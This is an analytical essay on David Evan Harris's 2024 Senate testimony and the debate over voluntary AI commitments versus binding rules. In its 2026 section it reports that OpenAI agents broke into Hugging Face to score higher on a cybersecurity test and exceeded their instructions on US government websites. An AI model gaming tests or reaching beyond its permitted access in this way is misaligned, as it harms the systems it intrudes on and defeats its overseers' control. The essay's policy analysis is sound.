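# David Evan Harris's September 2024 Senate testimony on AI: voluntary commitments, binding rules and state law

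## The hearing, the witness and his three claims

David Evan Harris, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked at Facebook (later Meta) from 2018 to 2023, testified about artificial intelligence to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He argued that AI companies do not regulate themselves, that Congress already had many of the remedies in draft, and that it still had time to pass them. Harris wanted Congress to replace voluntary commitments with binding rules. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about safety or conduct that no law obliges it to keep, while a binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or other enforcement. His opponents disagree with him about whether companies keep promises that no law enforces, what the rules should contain, and how much individual states can do.

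### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official web page for it, *Oversight of AI* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. This was their sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to a press release that Public (2024) distributed. At the first, in May 2023, they heard Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The second came in July 2023, days after the White House announced a set of company promises on AI, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) records. Microsoft's Brad Smith and Nvidia's William Dally appeared at another, alongside the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who called for more than self-regulation,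 as summarized in IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The senators called people who had worked inside the companies and left to testify at the September 2024 session. Hawley explained why in his opening remarks, transcribed in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024). He said executives had given the subcommittee rosy predictions and always seemed to have a large financial interest in them, and that former staff could test what the executives had promised. Blumenthal had in mind a promise from Altman, who had sat in Blumenthal's office and assured him that safeguards and "red teams" (testers who attack a system to find its faults) would prevent the dangers they were discussing.

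Harris shared the panel with three others:

- Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, gave her post as director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; she had also served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023.
- William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI researching how humans might understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024 because he thought the company was not preparing adequately for the systems it was trying to build.
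- Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Microsoft and Google, helped to introduce model cards, documents that set out what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. She worked at the AI company Hugging Face by then, but testified in a personal capacity.

The hearing was a reasonable way to check executives' statements against what staff had seen, but the panel was one-sided. No witness spoke for an AI company, and all four wanted more government involvement, so the companies' best answers to Harris have to come from elsewhere.

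Accounts of the session contain errors. The transcript, which Hendrix describes as lightly edited, garbles several names: Blumenthal appears to address a "Mr. Evans and Mr. Harrison", Berkeley's Haas School of Business becomes the "Haes School", and the California legislator Gail Pellerin becomes "Gail Pein". Another error changes the meaning. In the transcript, Harris warns of automated "sex schemes" aimed at children, but the text he submitted, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024), has "sextortion schemes", which means blackmail with sexual images. CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account from Princeton University by someone who attended, credits Harris with an analogy to credit cards that the transcript attributes to Toner. In the analogy, regulation made banks pay for card fraud, which pushed them to invent better security.

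### Harris's career and his stake

At Facebook and Meta, Harris worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams. He helped lead efforts to combat online election interference and protect public figures, and he drove research on the ethics and governance of AI. He told the senators that neither team still existed. This is accurate for the responsible AI team, but it leaves out what happened to the staff. Meta broke the team up in November 2023 and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, planned to move most of its members to the group building generative AI products. A Meta spokesman, Jon Carvill, said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. It is fair to ask whether a safety team keeps its influence once its members report to product managers, but that is a separate question from whether Meta dropped the work.

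After leaving Meta, Harris taught courses on AI ethics, civic technology and social movements at the Haas School, according to *David Evan Harris*, his University of California profile at CITRIS. He is a sociologist by training, with a master's degree from the University of São Paulo, according to his older Flickr profile. He was open about the limits of that background. When Blumenthal asked the panel how soon AI might match human intelligence, Harris replied that his work had been on bias, deepfakes and harm to children. (A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not.) He said he had found it difficult to decide what he thought about the risk of human extinction, but when he sat with computer scientists who had devoted their careers to that risk, he found almost no disagreement between their list of policies and his.

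He was also an advocate, which matters more than his degree when weighing his testimony. Harris advised the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which the campaign group California Common Cause had launched on Election Day 2023. Common Cause's *Groundbreaking New Institute Launched to Combat Dangers of AI & Disinformation* (2023) says CITED was created to fight the threats that AI, deepfakes and disinformation pose to elections. CITED then sponsored a package of bills in the California legislature. Common Cause's *Bills to Address AI's Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles* describes massive opposition to them from the technology industry. Harris had helped to write two bills on election deepfakes, and both were waiting for the governor's signature on the day of the hearing.

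The California bills that Harris recommended to the Senate as a framework for sensible regulation were his own work, and he was still fighting the industry lobbyists whose behaviour in Sacramento he described. He hid none of this, and his written statement says that binding AI regulation had been his priority since he left Meta. His account of what he saw at Facebook is first-hand evidence, but his judgement that the California bills are good models should carry less weight, as any author's opinion of his own drafts would.

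### The opening statement

Harris began by calling self-regulation a myth, and gave Facebook as his example. In 2018 the company tried to make time on its platforms "time well spent" by showing fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. He said that TikTok filled the gap, and that Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win back market share with Reels, essentially the same kind of video they had tried to reduce. He concluded that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its place.

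This is an argument about competition, and it holds even if every company keeps its promises. In Harris's account, Facebook did what it said it would do and lost ground to TikTok as a result. A law would have helped by holding TikTok to the same standard. The example is weak evidence, though, because Harris gave no figures and TikTok might have grown just as quickly if Facebook had changed nothing. It also fits poorly with his answer to the first question of the hearing. Blumenthal asked whether every company was cutting its trust and safety team, the staff who write and enforce rules against abuse of a product. Harris replied that he knew of one company, TikTok, that had been hiring such people, many of them let go by its rivals.

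On AI, Harris said that the White House commitments of 2023 and the AI Elections Accord of 2024 were positive steps, but that there had been "very little clear progress" on what the companies had promised in them. In his milder written version, he said only that such agreements are not enough. He wanted legislation with "shalls rather than mays", meaning wording that requires companies to act rather than merely permitting them to. In his view, a law full of mays is another voluntary commitment, and he wrote that he had seen lobbyists arrive at the last minute to change "shall" to "may".

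Harris also argues in his written statement that companies cannot expect trust when "they don't even trust themselves", since most of their chief executives were asking for regulation. He attached quotations from ten of them, but they do not all ask for the same thing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Arvind Krishna of IBM supported regulation as long as it was "light touch". Mark Zuckerberg agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", which commits him to very little. Harris partly concedes this when he warns that executives may want regulation, but often not the regulation under consideration.

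Harris next claimed that Congress did not need to invent anything, because Blumenthal and Hawley had already published a bipartisan framework for an AI law. He singled out two of its elements as essential. The first would make companies liable for their products, meaning legally responsible for paying when those products cause harm. The second would require them to embed provenance data in what their systems generate, so that it carries a hard-to-remove record that AI made it. He also welcomed a pending bill to label some AI-generated election material.

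Last came the horses. The proverb is about shutting the barn door after the horse has bolted, and Blumenthal had opened the hearing with the fear that Congress was about to do this with AI, as he thought it had with social media. Harris answered that only the ponies had got out. The Clydesdales, a breed of very large draught horse, and the centaurs were still behind the door. In the spoken version these were:

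- realistic video deepfakes, and live audio ones that could interact with millions of people at once;
- personalised phone calls carrying election disinformation;
- automated sextortion of children on a large scale.

The written list overlaps with this one but adds hundreds of thousands of independently operating chatbots that spread malicious viewpoints, and unchecked AI decisions about jobs, loans, insurance prices and prison sentences. Harris seems to have been unsure whether to call the last item a future harm, since he listed it as one in writing but said at the hearing that biased systems were already making decisions about people's lives.

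Much of the list is existing abuse made cheaper and larger in scale. Blumenthal had just described voice-cloning fraud against the elderly and fake sexual images of schoolchildren as already happening. Harris's claim that there was still time is therefore mostly about scale, and he gave no date when it would stop being true. He also allowed an exception for models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Later in the hearing he said that once a company releases them, "you never get them back". New rules can't recall the models already released, so his case for acting rests on those still to come.

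### The promises he had in mind

Both of the agreements that Harris named were public, detailed and signed by most of the large AI companies. Seven signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, in the list that the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* gives. Eight more followed that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration's Commitment for AI Safety* reported. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

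1. test their models for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against theft, including by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks (signals placed in the content itself);
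6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

An outsider can check some of the commitments, such as whether a company has published a report on a new model. The eighth describes what the companies would presumably have done anyway. Where a commitment refers to particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than anything released by July 2023, so GPT-4 and its contemporaries were exempt. The watermarking commitment leaves out text. The companies also promised, under the seventh commitment, to work on "empowering trust and safety teams", so Harris's complaint that those teams had shrunk dramatically bears on whether they kept that promise.

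Harris agreed with the drafters that the voluntary commitments were not a substitute for law. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The AI Elections Accord was narrower and looser. Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The number of signatories later reached 27, according to the conference's page on the accord. The accord covered convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake a candidate or an election official, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. The AI Elections Accord's full text, *A Tech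 Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers, and its eight steps run only "through 2024".

The commitments are weakly worded. Signatories were "seeking to" detect deceptive content on their platforms, "seeking to appropriately address" what they detected, and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate". Addressing a deepfake "may include" publishing a policy about deepfakes. The text provides for no outside check and no consequence if a company does nothing. This is the kind of optional wording Harris described, though no lobbyist had to add it here, because the companies were writing rules for themselves. It also makes his charge harder to prove, since a company that promised only to seek to do something can show little clear progress without breaking its promise.

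Meta viewed both agreements more favourably. The day after Harris testified, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2024), told another Senate committee that the agreements would help guide the industry towards safer and more transparent AI and help keep harmful AI-generated content from interfering with elections.

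## Do AI companies keep promises that no law enforces?

In his opening statement and answers to Blumenthal, Harris argued that voluntary commitments fail because of companies' incentives. Companies that show restraint lose ground to competitors, as he believed Facebook had when it showed fewer viral videos. Regulators go after only the worst offender, and employees struggle to get promoted for preventing harm.

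Harris illustrated the point about regulators with a story he knew from at least two of the biggest technology companies. The companies are people running from a bear, and the bear is the regulator, which eats whoever is slowest. By this logic, a company doesn't need to be safe as long as it can point to a rival that is doing worse. If every company reasons this way, they can all cut their safety budgets together without any of them falling behind, and safety standards drop.

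Harris's argument about careers came from an acquaintance who told him, early in his time at Facebook, that people on teams like civic integrity "can never show impact", because they succeed when nothing happens. Harris had also heard of companies asking staff to demonstrate that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. Mitchell agreed, and said that people who work on safety are promoted more slowly, so fewer of them reach positions where they could change how the company behaves. Saunders said that managers at OpenAI often set a release date first and then decided how much safety work would fit. This is the best supported part of Harris's case, because the witnesses were describing their own workplaces. A law would fix this part least directly, although a legal duty would at least give safety staff something to show for their work.

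Harris's evidence that companies were retreating was weaker. He attached a report called "Big Tech Backslide" by the campaign group Free Press, which he considered the most comprehensive study so far of layoffs and abandoned election policies. He also cited reports that Elon Musk had let go 81% of Twitter's staff. That figure covers the whole workforce, not just trust and safety, and the cuts followed a change of owner rather than pressure from a less scrupulous rival.

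Hendrix's transcript of the hearing contains a better example than Facebook's lost market share. Asked about Meta's plan to train AI on British users' public posts, Toner said she believed the company was already doing the same in the United States and had held off in the UK because of privacy law. Harris then recalled that neither he nor anyone else with an American internet address could find the button that let Facebook and Instagram users opt out. He believed Meta had offered it only in the EU and perhaps the UK. If they remembered correctly, Meta treated the same kind of data differently depending on the law. But Meta had not promised Americans an opt-out, so the episode is evidence that laws change behaviour and shows little about whether companies keep their promises.

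### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Harris's most detailed case concerned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public index of billions of online images. Developers had used parts of the index to train the Stable Diffusion models. The Stanford researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known child abuse material, so they did not have to look at any of it, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

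Harris told the senators that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on "thousands of images" of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. "Thousands" therefore matches the suspected count, and Harris's own article, IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), uses "hundreds". Nobody has established how many of these images the model learned from, since only parts of the index went into training. Stability AI said it had filtered the data first, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Any number above zero is serious, but Harris should have used the confirmed figure.

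Later events support Harris better. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Thiel urged platforms to stop offering the older versions of the model and named one platform, Civitai, as lacking safeguards. Eight months later, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than six million times a month from Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Harris asked Runway why the model was still available, and Runway removed it days later.

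In his article he called this a triumph, "seemingly in response to our questions". At the hearing he was more careful and said it may or may not have been a response. Runway told reporters that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing makes Harris's version plausible. But the day before the removal, French authorities had charged Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging app Telegram, in a case partly about child abuse images. Harris said Durov's arrest showed that founders could be personally responsible for their platforms. If fear of prosecution moved Runway, the case is an even stronger argument for binding rules than the one Harris made.

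The model remained available after the removal. Civitai kept hosting it and hundreds of derivatives, and told Harris that it did not know what data the model had used and would act only on evidence of misuse. Harris told the senators that users had uploaded dozens of new copies to Hugging Face.

Harris presented all this as companies failing to keep a pledge, the Safety by Design principles, which two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, had announced in April 2024. Signatories agreed, among other things, to limit the distribution of models that people use to make abuse material. Civitai signed and kept hosting the model, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge. Stability AI also signed, but said that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Harris told the senators he believed Hugging Face had signed, but his article does not name it or Runway among the signatories. The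 case therefore includes one fairly clear breach, by Civitai, but it is better evidence that voluntary commitments don't bind companies that never make them.

Mitchell, who worked for Hugging Face but was not speaking for it, said she had not known about the remaining copies. She added that anyone who searches training data for abuse images risks breaking the law, so developers have to "try and see if it's there" without being allowed to look. She wanted the government to help. The legal risk is a good explanation of why developers might miss abuse images in a new dataset, but not of why a platform would keep hosting a model that researchers had already named.

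### The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly reply that Harris was comparing them with a law that did not exist. Seven companies had made promises to the White House by July 2023. Fourteen months later, Blumenthal still hoped the text of his bill would be available "very, very shortly".

Promises are also more flexible than binding rules. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise such schemes in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but accept that they let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. A rule that requires one method could do harm when nobody yet knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

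Some voluntary practices have since become legal requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, setting out what they would do if their models became dangerous. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), those frameworks inspired the promises that governments obtained from a larger group of companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI (2026) later explained how its practices matched legal requirements in California and the European Union. Legislators probably could not have written those requirements so soon without company practice to draw on.

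Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models before and after release. Toner called this "a great step forward", but said its success would depend on details such as timing and access. Mitchell thought independent tests could catch companies misleading the public about how well their products work.

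Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, most directly challenges Harris's account of competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can push its rivals to act more responsibly, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that the race to the bottom is also real, and that his strategy works better for a company in the lead. Amodei has an obvious interest in this theory and supports it mainly with his own experience of hiring. But Harris's Facebook story is also an anecdote, and talented staff may plausibly reward some kinds of restraint while users and investors punish others.

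### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues carried out the most systematic test of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every item, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, came last with 13%. The scores for individual promises varied even more:

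| What the company promised to do | Companies credited by Wang and colleagues, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks the commitment lists | 2 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
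| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises when keeping them also helps sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two credited with sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams, which fits Harris's complaint about those teams.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not quite the same as what they did. A company that kept a promise in private scored zero for it, and most of the commitments did not oblige anyone to publish. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where eleven companies scored nothing. Some of them hardly develop models, and a company can have good reasons not to describe its security. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies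 scored zero and none had full marks.)

Other scoring choices raised the companies' results. Companies that make no audio or image models passed the watermarking items automatically, and Meta received the child-protection point for its partnerships with child safety groups, even though its encryption prevents the detection of some abuse.

More importantly, nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the promises better suited its existing business. The spread also fits poorly with the bear story. If each company did just enough to beat the worst, the scores should cluster near the bottom, but OpenAI scored 70 points higher than Apple.

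A later promise is easier to check because companies could not keep it in secret. In Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework. Eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The AI Elections Accord is harder to assess because its wording is loose. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the 27 signatories' own accounts of what they had done, taking each claim as true. The companies could report in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's website or in reply to a request from the Center. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two channels. On average, they addressed about two-thirds of the eight pledges. Any company that reported nothing neglected at least the pledge to be transparent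 with the public.

The Center is not neutral, since it campaigns for regulation and had worked with Harris on a guide for election officials. But its method favoured the companies, and their results were still poor. The Center also found that TikTok, the less responsible company in Harris's story about Facebook, was one of only six signatories to answer all three requests.

Neither review existed when Harris told the Senate that there had been "very little clear progress". He was too harsh on the largest AI companies, and at the same hearing he said that Google's watermarking system, SynthID, "looks good". He was about right about many of the smaller signatories, and about the promises that are expensive or hard for outsiders to check.

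### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading companies slowed their own work at some cost, which is more than Harris's account would predict. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, paused its largest training run, and added monitoring that raised computing costs by about 20% on the work it covered.

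Besides the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites another reason, early evidence that a coming model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Toner had told the senators in 2024 that this framework was a good idea if OpenAI carried it out. So a voluntary rule seems to have influenced a costly decision.

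OpenAI halted training again in September after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later, the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The training pause ended on 1 October. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described training runs with no live internet access and a system that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

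Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. By September Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and at the end of November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

This was not all publicity, but OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the first round of changes that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside monitors with bank regulators, because banks obey regulators for fear of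 serious government penalties.

Lawmakers were also pressing the companies to slow down, although President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The companies have moved close to Harris's view on competition. OpenAI now argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies all took part and could show that they had slowed, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the Axios headline, in which everyone would prefer that all slow down but each gains by racing ahead. The pauses barely test the idea, because a rival can gain very little from a stop of a week or two. A company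 would have to hold back for many months, while others did not, before anyone could measure what it lost.

It should be easier to find out whether a legal duty works better than a promise, because California and the EU now legally require much of what companies volunteered at Seoul. If the companies that ignored their promise publish safety frameworks once a law obliges them to, Harris will have strong evidence for his claim. If they still publish nothing, or publish documents that their own staff ignore, the problem is enforcement, and a legal requirement alone will not be enough. Checking whether companies follow their frameworks would require auditors with access to internal records, which neither Wang and colleagues nor the Brennan Center had.

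## What binding federal rules should contain

Harris told the senators that they had already drafted most of the answer. He meant the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, an outline that Blumenthal and Hawley released in September 2023. The text that Senator Blumenthal's office published has five parts:

1. **Licensing.** Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report incidents.
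2. **Legal accountability.** The oversight body could act against companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm, and victims could sue them.
3. **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
4. **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy, limits and safety. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or mark them by some other technical means.
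5. **Protection of consumers and children.** Companies would have to tell people when AI makes important decisions about them, and people could ask for a human review.

The outline did not define a "sophisticated" model or specify which test results should lead a company to lose its licence. CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner worked, pointed out that Congress would need to define the key elements before anyone could license AI firms properly. Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but there was still no bill text when Harris testified in September 2024. Harris was therefore endorsing principles, and he knew from California how much a law can change before its wording is final.

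Harris told Senator Dick Durbin that he would have recommended licensing and registration, liability, and provenance even if he had never read the framework.

### Licensing

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a licence would do. According to Hendrix's transcript, Harris replied that lawyers and doctors need one to practise and lose it if they violate their profession's code. He said he saw no reason to treat technology differently. Kennedy then asked what the code should contain. Harris said developers should design AI systems so that they can't harm people, don't discriminate and don't give incorrect advice that hurts someone.

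This was the least developed part of his testimony. No general-purpose model or doctor could meet a rule against ever harming anyone. Medical licensing works because doctors broadly agree on what competent care is. AI developers had no such agreement, and Toner wrote that there was no accepted method for assessing a model's risks. The framework's conditions are more practical than Harris's code because an official can check whether a company tested a model before releasing it.

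Kennedy also asked whether the government would need an agency to enforce the code. The framework includes one, but Harris said there were several interesting proposals and mentioned Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham law professor who has written about a malpractice regime for AI engineers. Malpractice law makes professionals pay when their work falls below the standard of their profession and injures someone. In AI, it might give engineers a personal reason to resist the pressure for rushed releases that Saunders described at OpenAI. But courts would first need a professional standard to judge engineers against, and fault could be hard to assign because hundreds of people may work on one model.

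### Liability

The framework would give victims a private right of action, so they could sue without waiting for a regulator. It would also clarify that Section 230, which generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought this could bring many lawsuits. Harris wanted companies to face that risk, and two days after the hearing he told Axios (2024) that companies producing and hosting sexual abuse images "appear to have faced no legal consequences".

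Kennedy raised the main objection when he asked why existing tort and contract law was not enough. (Tort law lets people sue over injuries, and contract law over broken agreements.) Toner answered that it was very unclear how the law should divide responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product. The closest precedent was liability for faulty software and poor cybersecurity, which she understood many experts considered unsuccessful. She still thought clearer rules could help, because liability adapts to the facts of each case.

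That is a good reply to Kennedy, but it creates a problem for Harris. If liability has worked badly for software, a law that simply declares AI companies liable may work badly too. Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows the difficulty, because one company created it, another funded it and others hosted it. Harris never said which of them should pay, or whether all should.

### Provenance data

Kennedy asked whether provenance meant telling consumers that they were dealing with a robot. Harris said that this was one part of it, and then described three techniques for marking content:

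- A visible watermark is a label on an image, recording, video or text. It is easy to understand, but anyone can crop a label off a picture.
- A hidden watermark is a signal inside the content, such as a pattern of pixels that people don't notice. It is harder to remove.
- A digital fingerprint is a unique identifier for a piece of content, which goes into a database so that others can recognise the content later. Companies already track child abuse images and terrorist material this way.

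Kennedy asked how a hidden watermark would help consumers. Harris replied only that it is harder to remove, which doesn't answer the question. A hidden watermark helps consumers if the platform showing them the image checks for it and tells them the result. Fingerprints also need platforms to do this, and they depend on AI companies adding each new item to the database. A duty to embed provenance data therefore needs a matching duty on platforms to check for it, but Harris's opening statement mentioned only the first.

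Harris also wanted provenance data in AI-generated content generally, whereas the framework's watermarking rule covers deepfakes. Mitchell agreed that watermarks were key to tracing the source of abusive images, but described invisible watermarks as "open research".

### Open weights

Provenance rules are weakest for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can often remove the software that adds the watermark. Harris warned the senators that companies had pushed very hard to fully exempt open-source AI from the European Union's AI Act, and would probably ask Congress for the same. He wanted no exemptions from any AI law, because nobody can recall a model after release. He also said several companies had released their models without significant safety testing.

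Mitchell, whose employer, Hugging Face, hosts such models, proposed deciding case by case how open each should be, based on the harm one can foresee. She described a "gradient of openness" from fully closed to fully open. Hugging Face had built gates that allow access only to people who provide personal information or show a certificate of training.

Gating is useful for research data and moderately risky models, but it controls only the first download. Someone who passes the gate can post a copy elsewhere, as users did with Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Runway removed it. Harris was right that this calls for stricter checks before release. But he did not address how "no exemptions" would apply to duties that are impossible to carry out once the weights are public, such as withdrawing a faulty model. A law that imposed those duties on open models would effectively ban open release. Congress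 could combine the two positions by requiring the same tests of every powerful model and using the results to decide how openly a company may release it.

### Do all the risks need the same remedies?

The policies that Harris said he shared with researchers worried about human extinction were liability, licensing, registration and provenance. He said that these would address bias, disinformation, harm to children and the catastrophic misuse of very advanced AI. The other witnesses' proposals overlap with his less than this suggests:

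| Measure | Witnesses who called for it | In the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registration | Harris | Yes |
| Liability | Harris, Toner | Yes |
| Watermarks and other provenance data | Harris, Mitchell | Yes, for deepfakes |
| Independent testing or audits | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | Yes, through audits by the oversight body |
| Disclosure of how companies build and test models | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | Yes |
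| Protection for whistleblowers | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | No |
| Public funding for research | Toner, Mitchell | No |
| More technical experts in government | Harris, Toner | No |

Toner's six measures were transparency, research, audits, whistleblower protection, government expertise and clearer liability. She did not ask for AI companies to be licensed, but she did suggest a federal authority to license their auditors. Saunders wanted outsiders to test models before and after release and to share the results. Mitchell wanted companies to document their data and models, and to study foreseeable harms before starting development.

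Licensing can address nearly every risk, but only because the government can attach almost any condition to a licence. A test for bias in loan decisions has little in common with a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so the conditions would have to differ by risk. Liability works best for harms with an identifiable victim and a company that can afford to pay. It helps less when people don't know that an algorithm turned them down, which is why the framework's duty to notify them matters. It helps least in a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate the victims. Provenance data is valuable against deepfakes but does almost nothing about biased lending or weapons.

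The biggest gap in Harris's short list is testing for dangerous capabilities. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and that developers might miss such an ability without rigorous tests. He favoured rules that impose extra requirements once a model reaches a dangerous level. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models. None of Harris's three elements deals directly with theft. Harris endorsed the whole framework, which commits him to testing before release, so leaving testing off the list is a flaw in his summary more than in his position.

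Other senators had already drawn up a different list. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, for only the largest and most advanced models. This framework would leave out most of what Harris had worked on. His claim is true of the regulatory structure, since one regulator could oversee all these risks, but much less true of what the regulator would require.

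### The case against binding rules

Critics of licensing say that it protects dominant companies. An established company has lawyers and testing staff to deal with a regulator, and a start-up may not. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. A skeptical reader could take his support as evidence for the critics' view.

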